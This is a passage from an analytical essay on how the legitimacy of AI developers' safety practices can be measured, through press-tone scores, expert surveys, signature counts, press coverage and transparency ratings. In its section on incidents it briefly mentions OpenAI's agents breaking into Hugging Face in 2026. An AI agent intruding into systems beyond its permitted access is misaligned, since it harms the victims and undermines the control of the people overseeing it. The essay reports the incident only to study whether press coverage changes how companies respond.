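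The formula is easier to understand as a product. When favourable items are in the majority, the score is the favourable share of all items, f/t, multiplied by the favourable lead as a share of all items, (f − u)/t. In the example these are 0.6 and 0.4, and their product is again 0.24. Both shares have the total as their denominator, so neutral items reduce the score twice.

A researcher who considered neutral items uninformative could drop them. The total would fall to 16 and the score would rise to 96/256, or 0.375, even though the coverage had not changed. The table shows how changes in coverage affect the score.

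| Coverage | f | u | Neutral | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Neutral items dropped | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0.375 |
| Many more neutral items | 12 | 4 | 84 | 100 | About 0.01 |
| A quarter as much coverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.24 |
| One favourable item | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A score that includes neutral items measures the tone of everything people read about the practice, while a score that leaves them out measures the balance of opinion among the items that expressed one. Either can be useful, but scores from studies that keep neutral items should not be compared with scores from studies that drop them.

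Including neutral items in the score can understate the legitimacy of established practices. As a practice becomes routine, journalists may stop praising it and simply mention that a company has done it. These mentions count as neutral and pull the score towards zero, even though cognitive legitimacy would probably produce this kind of unremarkable coverage. A new practice that journalists applaud could therefore score higher than an established one that everybody expects. Reporting the numbers of favourable (f), unfavourable (u) and neutral items alongside the score would let readers distinguish the two cases.

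Irrelevant articles raise a similar problem. Janis and Fadner distinguished neutral content from irrelevant content, and their original formula divided by the product of relevant content and total content. If a search for articles about model testing also returned 10 irrelevant ones, the score in the example would be 96/(20 × 30), or 0.16. Deephouse's version avoids this by counting only items about the bank.

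The score doesn't account for the number of items, as the last two rows of the table show. A practice with five items can score the same as one with 20, and a practice with only one article gets the highest possible score if that article is favorable. Small AI companies may attract only a handful of articles in a year, so one journalist's opinion could decide the result.

Rating errors also matter when few items are rated. In one check of Deephouse's ratings, a colleague agreed with him on 65 of 71 items. In a second check, using articles from a different year, another colleague agreed on 83.3% of items. If a second rater of the 20 items about model testing moved three from favourable to neutral, the score would fall from 0.24 to 0.11.

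#### Who gets covered, and by whom

Deephouse's data contained 526 cases, each a single bank in a single year, but only the 265 in which newspapers had covered the bank had a press score. Larger banks and those in the central cities were more likely to be covered. Deephouse left the cases without coverage unscored and applied a statistical correction for the selection. Scoring them zero would have treated a lack of coverage as evenly balanced coverage.

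Studies of AI developers would face the same difficulty, since journalists are likely to write about the large companies. A lack of press coverage of a small company's safety practices may mean that it has none, that it has ordinary ones, or that no reporter has asked.

The choice of newspapers also matters. *How media pluralism navigates ideological orientations* (Valič, Rončević and Tomšič, 2023) applied the coefficient to 1,434 texts published by ten Slovenian news sites between March and September 2020. The largest site had 36% of the group's combined search audience, and the two smallest had 2% each. Deephouse gave every article equal weight, which here would make a story on a small site count as much as one on the largest. Equal weighting may be reasonable for studying what journalists think, but it is harder to defend for studying what the public reads.

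Valič and colleagues found that most of the news sites they studied were considerably more unfavourable to the centre-right government than to the centre-left opposition, and took this as evidence of a left-wing press. The difference in tone alone cannot establish that, because a government that made more mistakes would also attract more criticism. They suggested a better test, which is to check whether the tone changed under a later left-wing government. Researchers who find hostile coverage of a developer need a similar comparison before they attribute it to the press or to the company's conduct.

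### Surveys of experts

Surveys can avoid several of these problems, because researchers choose the question and can ask about a practice without mentioning any company. The best-known example for AI safety practices dates from spring 2023, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports what specialists said "AGI labs" should do. In the paper, this term covers companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks) or doing similar research.

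The survey was sent to 92 people, and 51 responded (55.4%). Participants rated up to 50 statements, 30 of them compulsory, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For the average statement, 85.2% agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for seven statements, including those on dangerous-capability tests, risk assessment before deployment and third-party model audits.

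#### Who answered

Schuett and colleagues selected people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged that their list probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggested that later surveys include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, so about half were saying how their own employers, or their employers' rivals, should behave. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation.

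The percentages may also not represent everyone invited, because 41 people did not reply. If 98% of the 51 respondents agreed with a statement, that is 50 people, or 54% of the 92 invited. Agreement across the whole group could be anywhere from 54% to 99%. It was probably nearer the top, since there is no sign that the people who did not reply opposed safety tests, but there are no responses from them to confirm this.

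Lab employees agreed with the statements more than others did, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. This may be because some of the statements came from what the labs were already doing or planning.

On some demanding statements, lab employees instead showed less support than other respondents. They gave an average of 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while other respondents gave 1.9. For notifying a government before deployment, the averages were 0.5 among lab employees and 1.5 among academics. The sample was small and neither difference was statistically significant, so these results are only weak evidence that support inside companies falls when a practice would constrain them.

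#### What agreement cost

Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, which allows about 22 seconds per statement even for someone who answered only the 30 compulsory ones. They did not have to choose between practices, assign a budget or accept a delay, so they could strongly support all 50 without considering whether any company could afford them together.

The 21 participants in a workshop held during the survey period pointed out that a company may accept lower profits for greater safety only if its competitors do the same. They also mentioned that competition law might restrict cooperation, and that a company's record of the risks it had found could be used as evidence against it in court. For these reasons, a practice with almost unanimous support might still not spread.

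A survey on AI safety practices could include trade-offs in its questions. It could ask whether a company should delay a release by three months for an outside audit, or have respondents divide a fixed sum among ten practices. Agreement would almost certainly be lower than in a survey that leaves out trade-offs, but the answers would be more useful to a company deciding what to do first.

#### How the wording affected the answers

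In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, one statement said labs should take "extensive measures" to assess risks, and another said they should pause when "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" appear. Two people could agree with both statements and still disagree about how to apply them to actual cases. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, and that respondents may have had different dates in mind because the statements did not specify when labs should act. They still considered the broad agreement useful as a basis for others to work out the details.

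Familiarity also influenced the answers. Respondents rated two similarly phrased statements, one that labs should adopt security standards and one that they should adopt a framework for "enterprise risk management", a method of managing risk across a whole organisation. The first averaged 1.5 and the second 1.0, and about a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the second. The paper suggests that many may not have recognised the term. In Suchman's terms, enterprise risk management lacked cognitive legitimacy with this audience, so its lower rating is weak evidence that experts had considered the method and found it less valuable.

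The survey's 50 statements did not include system cards or whistleblower protection, which appear only among the additional practices that respondents proposed. A low or missing figure in an expert survey may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of questions.

#### From measurement to influence

Schuett and colleagues wanted their survey to help establish best practices, which they expected to inform technical standards and eventually law. Publishing a figure of 98% can contribute to that process, because readers learn that nearly all the experts agree. But the survey is difficult to use as evidence of why a practice later spread, because it can both encourage agreement and record it. The companies were already developing dangerous-capability tests in 2023, so the survey partly recorded a consensus that existed within them.

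The results of Schuett's 2023 survey are now a historical baseline. Several of the practices have since entered company frameworks or legislation, and disagreement has moved to details that the survey's statements left open, such as whether a company may lower a safeguard because a rival has none. The grades that seven experts gave for the 2026 *AI Safety Index* do not update the survey, because those experts judged companies rather than practices.

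A Delphi study could suit the newer questions better. Organisers question the same panel over several rounds, and before each new round they show members an anonymous summary of the group's answers, often with reasons. This would help explain why people agree, which the 2023 survey did not ask. One weakness is that panel members may move towards the majority because they are tired of disagreeing, rather than because they have learned something. A careful report would give both the first-round and final answers, and the number of people who dropped out.

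### Counting signatures

An open letter or joint statement produces a simpler number than a survey does, because it only counts the people or organisations willing to sign publicly. This count does not measure what share of the relevant group agrees, since readers seldom know how many people the organisers approached, and those who disagree have nowhere to record it.

An open letter lists the people who support a statement but leaves out those who were asked and did not agree. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, the least popular statement was that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models. The published percentages imply that 38 people answered, of whom 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, 11 were neutral and 6 did not know. If the organisers had circulated the same statement as an open letter, they might truthfully have announced that 16 leading experts supported it, and readers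 could not have learned from the letter that most of the people asked had not agreed.

Signatories also influence one another. Survey respondents answered anonymously, but someone invited to sign a letter can often see who has already signed. If 50 researchers sign because a famous colleague did, the letter has 51 signatures but perhaps far fewer independent judgements. Adoption curves have the same problem, and the final count cannot resolve it. The order and dates of the signatures might help, if the organisers kept them.

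Wording affects signature counts more than survey percentages, because organisers usually want as many names as possible and can write the letter to attract them. A call for "responsible development" will attract people who would refuse to sign a call for a six-month delay. A letter may also combine several demands, and readers cannot tell from a signature which of them persuaded the signer. Two letters with a thousand names each may therefore represent very different amounts of support for any one practice.

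Signing a public statement is riskier for some people than for others. A retired professor who supports whistleblower protection risks little, while an employee who signs a criticism of their own company may endanger their career. Fifty names from inside a company could therefore be stronger evidence of conviction than several hundred from outside, although employees may have grievances unrelated to the practice. Statements that praise a named company for a practice are also hard to interpret, since some signers may be expressing confidence in the company and others support for the practice wherever it occurs.

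Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and 12 of them had published a framework by December 2025. The number of signatures is an accurate count of the companies that adopted the commitments, but it overstates how many had published a framework by that date.

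## How press coverage changes what developers do

The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments gave journalists a list of promises to check. A report that a company has broken one of them can lead the company to change, but only if a journalist learns of the breach, readers notice the story, and some of those readers are able to penalize the company. The company then makes the change, issues a statement or does nothing.

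### Where the process can fail

In late March 2025 the newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a system card. That gap was easy to find, but a journalist usually needs a leaked document or an inside source to learn that a company ran its tests badly. Some of the best-placed sources have not been free to talk. OpenAI, for example, once had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

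Companies also influence what journalists write about by timing their announcements. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) found that nearly 60% of the British news articles about AI they sampled centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Their study is old and covers AI in general, not safety practices. If the pattern still holds, journalists are more likely to notice when a safety report is missing at a launch than when a company quietly stops repeating its tests six months later.

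Readers may miss the story even when a journalist finds it. OpenAI released a popular image generator in the same week as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Transformer remarked that the generator drew attention away from Google's model. The same news competed for attention with a complaint about Gemini's missing documentation.

A developer may lose no money when a widely read article criticizes it. A business that has already built a product on a model may find it cheaper to accept a missing safety report than to switch to another model. Legislators can impose larger costs, but they act slowly and have many other concerns.

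Finally, a company can wait for public attention to fade. The sociologist Brayden King, who studies boycotts, told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that boycotted companies might do better to "wait it out", because the public cannot follow any single controversy for long.

### Russian companies and the foreign press

It is hard to show that coverage changes what companies do, because the worst conduct tends to attract both more articles and more pressure of other kinds. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) found a way around this problem in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*. They studied corporate governance violations, in which a company mistreats its shareholders, in Russia between 1999 and 2002, and tested whether articles in the British and American press made companies more likely to reverse them.

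The researchers relied on the Hermitage Fund, which invested in Russian companies and deliberately sought press coverage of corporate abuses. Hermitage had most reason to publicise abuses at companies whose shares it owned, so the researchers used its holdings at the start of the period to predict which violations would receive extra coverage. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. Those holdings should have had little to do with how serious a later violation was, so if violations with this extra coverage were reversed more often, their seriousness was unlikely to explain the link.

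Press coverage made companies more likely to reverse violations. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, a blog post with the same title as the study, Zingales estimated that one more article in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised the chance of a reversal by five percentage points, for example from 20% to 25%.

The method assumes that Hermitage's shareholdings affected the outcome only through the press. If the fund also sued companies or complained to regulators more often where it owned shares, those actions would account for some of the effect attributed to the press. The study is still much better evidence of cause and effect than comparing companies with more and less coverage.

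Zingales added that coverage worked only when a company had violated a widely accepted norm. This could limit the press's influence on AI developers, because many safety practices are new and people still disagree about what they require. An article reporting that a company broke its own promise may have more effect, since most people think promises should be kept, even if they have never heard of system cards.

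The study also found that Hermitage's lobbying increased coverage. Campaigners who monitor AI developers can similarly increase coverage by telling journalists about the gaps they find. Coverage then partly reflects which companies and practices the campaigners chose to watch.

### Boycotts: concessions and changes of subject

Boycotts resemble campaigns for AI safety practices because in both, activists make a public demand and the company decides whether to meet it. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger at companies whose reputations had already declined.

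Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), an article about King's later work, covers 133 boycotts of 177 companies over the same years. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession.

These results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Russian study's. King compared heavily covered boycotts with lightly covered ones, so his results may not apply to boycotts that no newspaper mentioned. Journalists may also have written more about boycotts that already looked likely to succeed.

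Companies may concede partly because of the effect on their share price. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined this effect. According to the Kellogg School, a targeted company's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. An earlier analysis of 342 protests, also led by King, found that shares fell by 0.1% for every paragraph of coverage in *The New York Times*, and that the number of protesters made no difference.

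A falling share price could worry Google or Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, at least directly, in 2025, when neither had publicly traded shares. A boycott also threatens a company's sales in a way that a missing safety report usually doesn't, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much a company would lose from an article about a system card.

A company can also answer criticism by talking about something else. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied "prosocial claims", press releases in which companies publicise good works such as disaster relief, environmental programmes or support for schools. They counted boycotted companies' claims in the six months before and the six months after each of 221 boycotts was announced. For comparison, they matched each boycotted company with one of similar size, reputation and record of such claims.

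The boycotted companies made an average of 2.42 claims before the boycott and 3.37 after it. Over the same months, the average for the matched companies fell slightly, from 2.61 to about 2.4. The boycotts therefore seem to have led to roughly one additional claim per company. Each newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% increase in the rate of claims.

None of the press releases that companies issued after being boycotted mentioned the boycott. The releases were no more likely than earlier ones to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. McDonnell and King concluded that companies used the additional claims to dilute the bad publicity without acknowledging the activists' complaint. They added that the claims were not necessarily empty, because making them often can change a company.

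Together, the boycott studies suggest that heavier coverage produces both more concessions and more unrelated good news. A developer criticised for not publishing a safety report might respond by funding outside research, which could be valuable but would not replace the missing report. A study of press influence on AI developers should therefore count only responses that concern the practice in question.

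The press also covers some companies more than others. The Kellogg School reports that boycotts of highly admired companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies that *Fortune* magazine did not rank. Press pressure may likewise change Google's safety practices more than those of a small, little-known developer.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as the best model on several common tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three earlier promises by Google to publish information about such models, made at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The White House commitment was the most specific and covered major public releases more powerful than the industry's existing best. It called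 for reports on safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where the results were safe to publish.

Transformer published its article within days of the release, after asking Google DeepMind for comment and getting no reply. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". When Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April, Google had still not released a model card.

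Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that Kevin Bankston, a governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, considered it "meager". It lacked important results, such as details of attempts to make the model produce instructions for biological weapons. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until the model was available to everyone.

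Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It considered the March release a preview and said that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version was fully available.

A longer report followed in late June. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list of the company's cards, gives 27 June as the Gemini 2.5 Pro card's last update. The detailed report was three months late if measured from the model's first public release, but roughly on time by Google's definition, because the final version of the model had come out earlier that month.

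In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that challenged this definition (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the governments and outside organisations that had tested each model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, a point its spokesperson had not addressed when Fortune asked in April.

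#### Whether the coverage made a difference

Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" a week before Fortune's article of 9 April, so the article could not have given Google the idea. But Google was replying to Fortune's questions, and Transformer had already drawn attention to the missing report. Google may have planned the report before either publication asked about it, or because they asked.

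Google DeepMind's list of model cards offers some evidence of what the company would have done without the press coverage. The list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released only as an experimental model. If Google did not normally publish cards for early versions, it had no reason of its own to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April, two months before the final version. The coverage would help explain why it did.

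The same list also supports a more routine explanation. Google updated the cards for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 10 and 15 April. It may have been working through a planned set of documents, or it may have been tidying up its records because journalists had started to look at them. The list gives only the date of each card's latest version, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

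On balance, press attention probably brought the short card forward, while the June report followed the schedule that Google had announced.

Google later began publishing at least some model cards at launch. It last updated the card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the day the model launched as a preview, and the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, the day that model launched, so both cards must already have existed on those days. The criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have contributed to this change, but so may the disclosure rules for AI developers that California and the European Union introduced during this period.

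### Companies that refused, delayed or acted early

Other companies responded differently to similar coverage. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, such as o3, scored higher on many tests. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's danger threshold. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

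OpenAI's argument had some basis in the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Google could not easily make the same argument about a model it had just described as leading the field. This difference may explain the two outcomes better than the amount of coverage does. The difference also fits the Russian finding, because readers could not be sure that OpenAI had broken a norm.

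OpenAI had responded differently two months earlier, when it released its Deep Research tool without a system card. It gave Transformer some information about its safety tests on request, and published the card weeks after the release. Nobody disputed that the tool needed a card, so only the timing was in question.

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed the deadline of 10 May. Three days later the news site TechCrunch reported the lapse, which a watchdog group called the Midas Project had noticed. xAI published the final framework on 20 August, more than three months after the article. In the meantime it had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which asks for such a framework. The code is at least as likely as the article to explain the August date.

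On 14 August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month, before the story was published.

According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the chatbot rules. Publication therefore revealed the rules to the public but not to the company, which makes the case unusually good evidence of press influence, although it concerns a rule that almost everyone would condemn. The day after publication, US Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them.

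The table measures each delay from the first article mentioned here, although reporters usually contact a company before they publish.

| Practice sought | First coverage | Company's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, longer report in late June | About three weeks for the card, three months for the report |
| Confirmation that a government body had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | Google named the UK AI Security Institute by 29 August | Up to 20 weeks |
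| Safety report for GPT-4.1 | Mid-April 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish one | No report |
| Final version of xAI's framework | 13 May 2025 | Published on 20 August | 14 weeks |
| Removal of Meta's rules on romantic chats with children | 14 August 2025 | Meta removed the passages after questions from Reuters | Changed before publication |

The delays depended partly on the size of the task, since removing a few sentences from an internal document takes less work than writing a safety report. They also depended on how easily each company could defend its failure. Meta had almost no defence, while Google could argue about what counted as a release and OpenAI could argue that its promise did not apply.

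These five requests do not show how often press coverage changes what developers do. They attracted attention partly because something notable happened, and a list drawn from press reports leaves out the gaps that journalists missed. It also leaves out companies that published a report on time because they feared a critical article. If that fear is common, the press has more influence than a count of articles and responses would suggest.

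### Separating an incident from its coverage

Gemini did not change between its release and the first article about its missing model card. Google already knew it had not published the card, so the main change was that other people now knew too. After an incident, it is harder to tell whether press coverage changed what a company did, because the incident gives the company reasons to act even if no newspaper reports it.

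After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI had reasons to act even without press coverage, because it had a technical fault to correct and a victim that could complain or take legal action. The article that linked the break-in to OpenAI's new safety rules appeared when the company was already rewriting them, so that article could not have prompted the rewrite, although earlier coverage could have.

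The content of a response can help separate these causes. Tighter limits on what agents can access would be useful to OpenAI whether or not the public knew about the break-in, so they are weak evidence of press influence. A public account of what went wrong is stronger evidence, because it does little to repair the fault and a company has more reason to publish one when customers and legislators are asking questions. But the victim might have demanded the account privately, or a regulator might have required it.

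A stronger test would follow the Russian study and look for something that affects how much coverage an incident receives but is unrelated to how serious it is, such as competing news. If two similar security failures became public in different weeks, and a major product launch crowded one out of the newspapers, researchers could compare what the two companies did next. They would need many such pairs, because any two incidents differ in other ways. They would also have to find the less publicised incidents through company disclosures or official records rather than the press.

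## How ratings change the companies they rate

A rating scores many companies on the same scale and is later repeated, whereas a news article usually covers one lapse at one company. Companies therefore know roughly what a rater will look for and can prepare. Social scientists call it "reactivity" when people or organisations change their behaviour because they are being measured. A developer shows reactivity when it starts testing its models to earn a better grade, and also when it rewrites an old document to make the right sentence easier for a rater to find.

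### How law schools reacted to their rankings

The best-known study of reactivity is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined how American law schools responded to the rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. They interviewed deans, professors and admissions staff, and identified two ways the rankings changed the schools.

One was a self-fulfilling prophecy. The magazine asked academics and lawyers to score each school's reputation, and those scores counted towards the next ranking. Few respondents knew much about most of the schools, so some relied on earlier rankings. A school that dropped in the rankings for a trivial reason could then get lower reputation scores and drop again.

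The other was commensuration, which turns different qualities into a single number. Once every school had a number, people could compare schools with very different aims, and a tiny difference in score could look like a real difference in quality.

Schools reacted by moving money and effort towards whatever the magazine counted. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high test scores and sent glossy brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey. Careers offices spent more time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs. Some schools gamed the rules, for example by placing students with weaker scores in part-time programmes, which the magazine did not count at the time.

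An AI developer with a poor grade for testing could similarly hire more testers or describe its existing tests at greater length. If the rater relies on documents, either might raise the grade by the same amount.

Law schools probably felt more pressure from their rankings than AI developers do from safety grades, because many applicants used the rankings to choose a school and few people choose a chatbot by its grade.

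### Environmental ratings and toxic emissions

Interviews show how people explain their reactions, but not how much an organisation would have changed without being rated. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel addressed this problem in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), using data on several hundred American companies. The ratings came from KLD, a firm that advised investors who wanted to avoid companies with poor social or environmental records.

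KLD expanded its coverage during the period Chatterji and Toffel studied, so many companies received their first rating because of the expansion and not because they had recently done anything good or bad. Chatterji and Toffel tracked the toxic emissions that the companies reported to the US government. Companies with a poor first rating later improved more than companies with a better rating or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply.

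The expansion was outside the companies' control, but KLD did not assign poor ratings at random. A company with an unusually bad year is likely to do better the next year whether or not anyone rates it (regression to the mean). The study measured emissions separately from the rating, which is a great advantage. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI developer's conduct is, so studies of AI ratings usually have to look for improvement in the ratings themselves.

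In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley (2015) studied whether companies also react when their peers are rated. They too used toxic emissions as the outcome, and tested whether emissions varied with the number of other companies in the same industry that had environmental ratings. Rated companies responded more when more of their peers were rated. Some unrated companies also changed their behaviour, though this depended more on circumstances.

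Unrated AI developers may also respond to a rating, which makes its effect harder to measure by comparing them with rated ones. If Microsoft or Cohere were unrated and improved its practices after seeing how a rater treated Google, the two groups would look alike, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the rating did nothing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-documented AI rating, measures how much companies tell the public. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published it three times since October 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

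*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Some relate directly to safety practices: whether a company reports risk tests when it releases a model, names its outside testers, publishes danger thresholds or discloses a whistleblower protection policy.

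Companies can submit a report that addresses each indicator. If a company doesn't, the researchers compile one from public sources. Two researchers then score each indicator independently, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions before discussing the rest. Each company sees its initial scores and can dispute them or disclose more. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

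| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which nine were unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

#### What companies disclosed because of the index

The clearest evidence that companies respond to being rated comes from 2024, when the researchers first asked companies for reports. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and every company that the researchers had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. Three smaller developers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer) earned about half of their points from new disclosures.

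Several companies revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used to train their main model, and others explained how they enforced their rules for users. The ratings almost certainly prompted these disclosures, because they appeared in reports that the raters had requested. Some companies also developed internal processes for preparing the reports, much as law schools gave their careers offices new work in response to rankings.

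These are changes in what companies disclose, and a company can describe a safety practice for the first time without having changed it. Some disclosures take very little effort. Several companies, for example, earned points by stating that they used no human labour to create training data.

Some disclosures also did not last. AI21 Labs gave figures for its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that answers a rater's question once may therefore have no plan to keep disclosing that information.

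#### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the drop as a decline in transparency, but noted that the criteria had changed. The drop overstates the change at individual companies, partly because the two averages cover different companies.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the 13-company index in 2025 and scored 21.5 on average. The other nine companies had also taken part in 2024. Scores or score changes have been published for eight of them, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than 10 points. The average fall across all nine was therefore only five or six points.

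Even that figure includes two companies, Anthropic and Mistral, that wrote their own reports in 2024 but left them to the researchers in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, although IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

A company's score depends heavily on who writes its report. In 2025 the companies that prepared their own averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Companies can reveal facts that no outsider could find, and they know where to find facts that are already public. An AI agent that searched alongside the researchers in 2025 found relevant material they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed material they had found on eight. The researchers had no such help in 2023, so part of the rise in scores in 2024 may have come from finding existing information rather than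 prompting new disclosures.

Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on inherently public facts, such as whether a company has released its model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. That difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that the reporting method explains a good part of the gap.

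Changes to the indicators also make scores hard to compare across years. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, and the researchers derived another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, because companies now have to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the new rules, so it is impossible to tell how much of a company's gain or loss comes from the rule changes.

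#### Did the lowest-rated companies improve most?

Six companies received scores in all three editions, and their first and last scores allow a rough comparison with the environmental studies.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

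The three companies with the lowest scores in 2023 all gained, and the two with the highest both lost. Chatterji and Toffel's results would predict this pattern, but six companies are too few to establish it. Regression to the mean could produce a similar one. Amazon and AI21 Labs also had the advantage of writing their own reports in 2025. Anthropic's 10-point gain is more informative because the researchers compiled its report in both years, although Anthropic discussed its scores with them at length.

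The losses at Meta and OpenAI also show that a high score gives a company little reason to remain open. Meta came first in 2023 but published no technical report for Llama 4, the model the researchers scored in 2025.

#### Why large developers stay in the middle

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. It met six indicators that no other company did, and was the only one to give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data. Writer followed with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66.

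All three sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM advertises its models to them as trustworthy. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still drew on the 2025 results to suggest questions for Brazilian companies to ask their suppliers, such as which data trained a model and how the supplier monitors it after release. A transparency score is probably worth more to a company whose customers ask such questions than to one that sells subscriptions to the public.

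IBM also followed the raters' instructions closely. Wan and colleagues had given companies an example answer for each indicator, and they observed that almost every IBM disclosure copied the example's format. This could be harmless and make reports easier to compare, but it also means that part of IBM's lead may come from knowing how to present its answers.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to seek a high one. That would limit a ranking's effect on companies in the middle, which have already avoided most of the embarrassment of a low rank.

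There are other explanations for the cluster. Large developers face lawsuits over copyrighted training data and regard their use of computing power as a trade secret, so they may be unwilling to disclose enough to reach the top. They also have big legal and policy departments that can easily produce the usage policies that earn points elsewhere. The researchers' interpretation would be more convincing if large developers had raised their scores after a poor result and then stopped once they were safely in the middle. Amazon's scores fit this pattern, rising from 12 in 2023 to 41 in 2024 and then slipping to 39, but the other four developers had not started near the bottom.

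### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than disclosure. The institute openly intends it to change companies' behaviour by creating "reputational pressure" that offsets the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. The 2024 edition covered six companies, and the summer 2026 edition covers nine.

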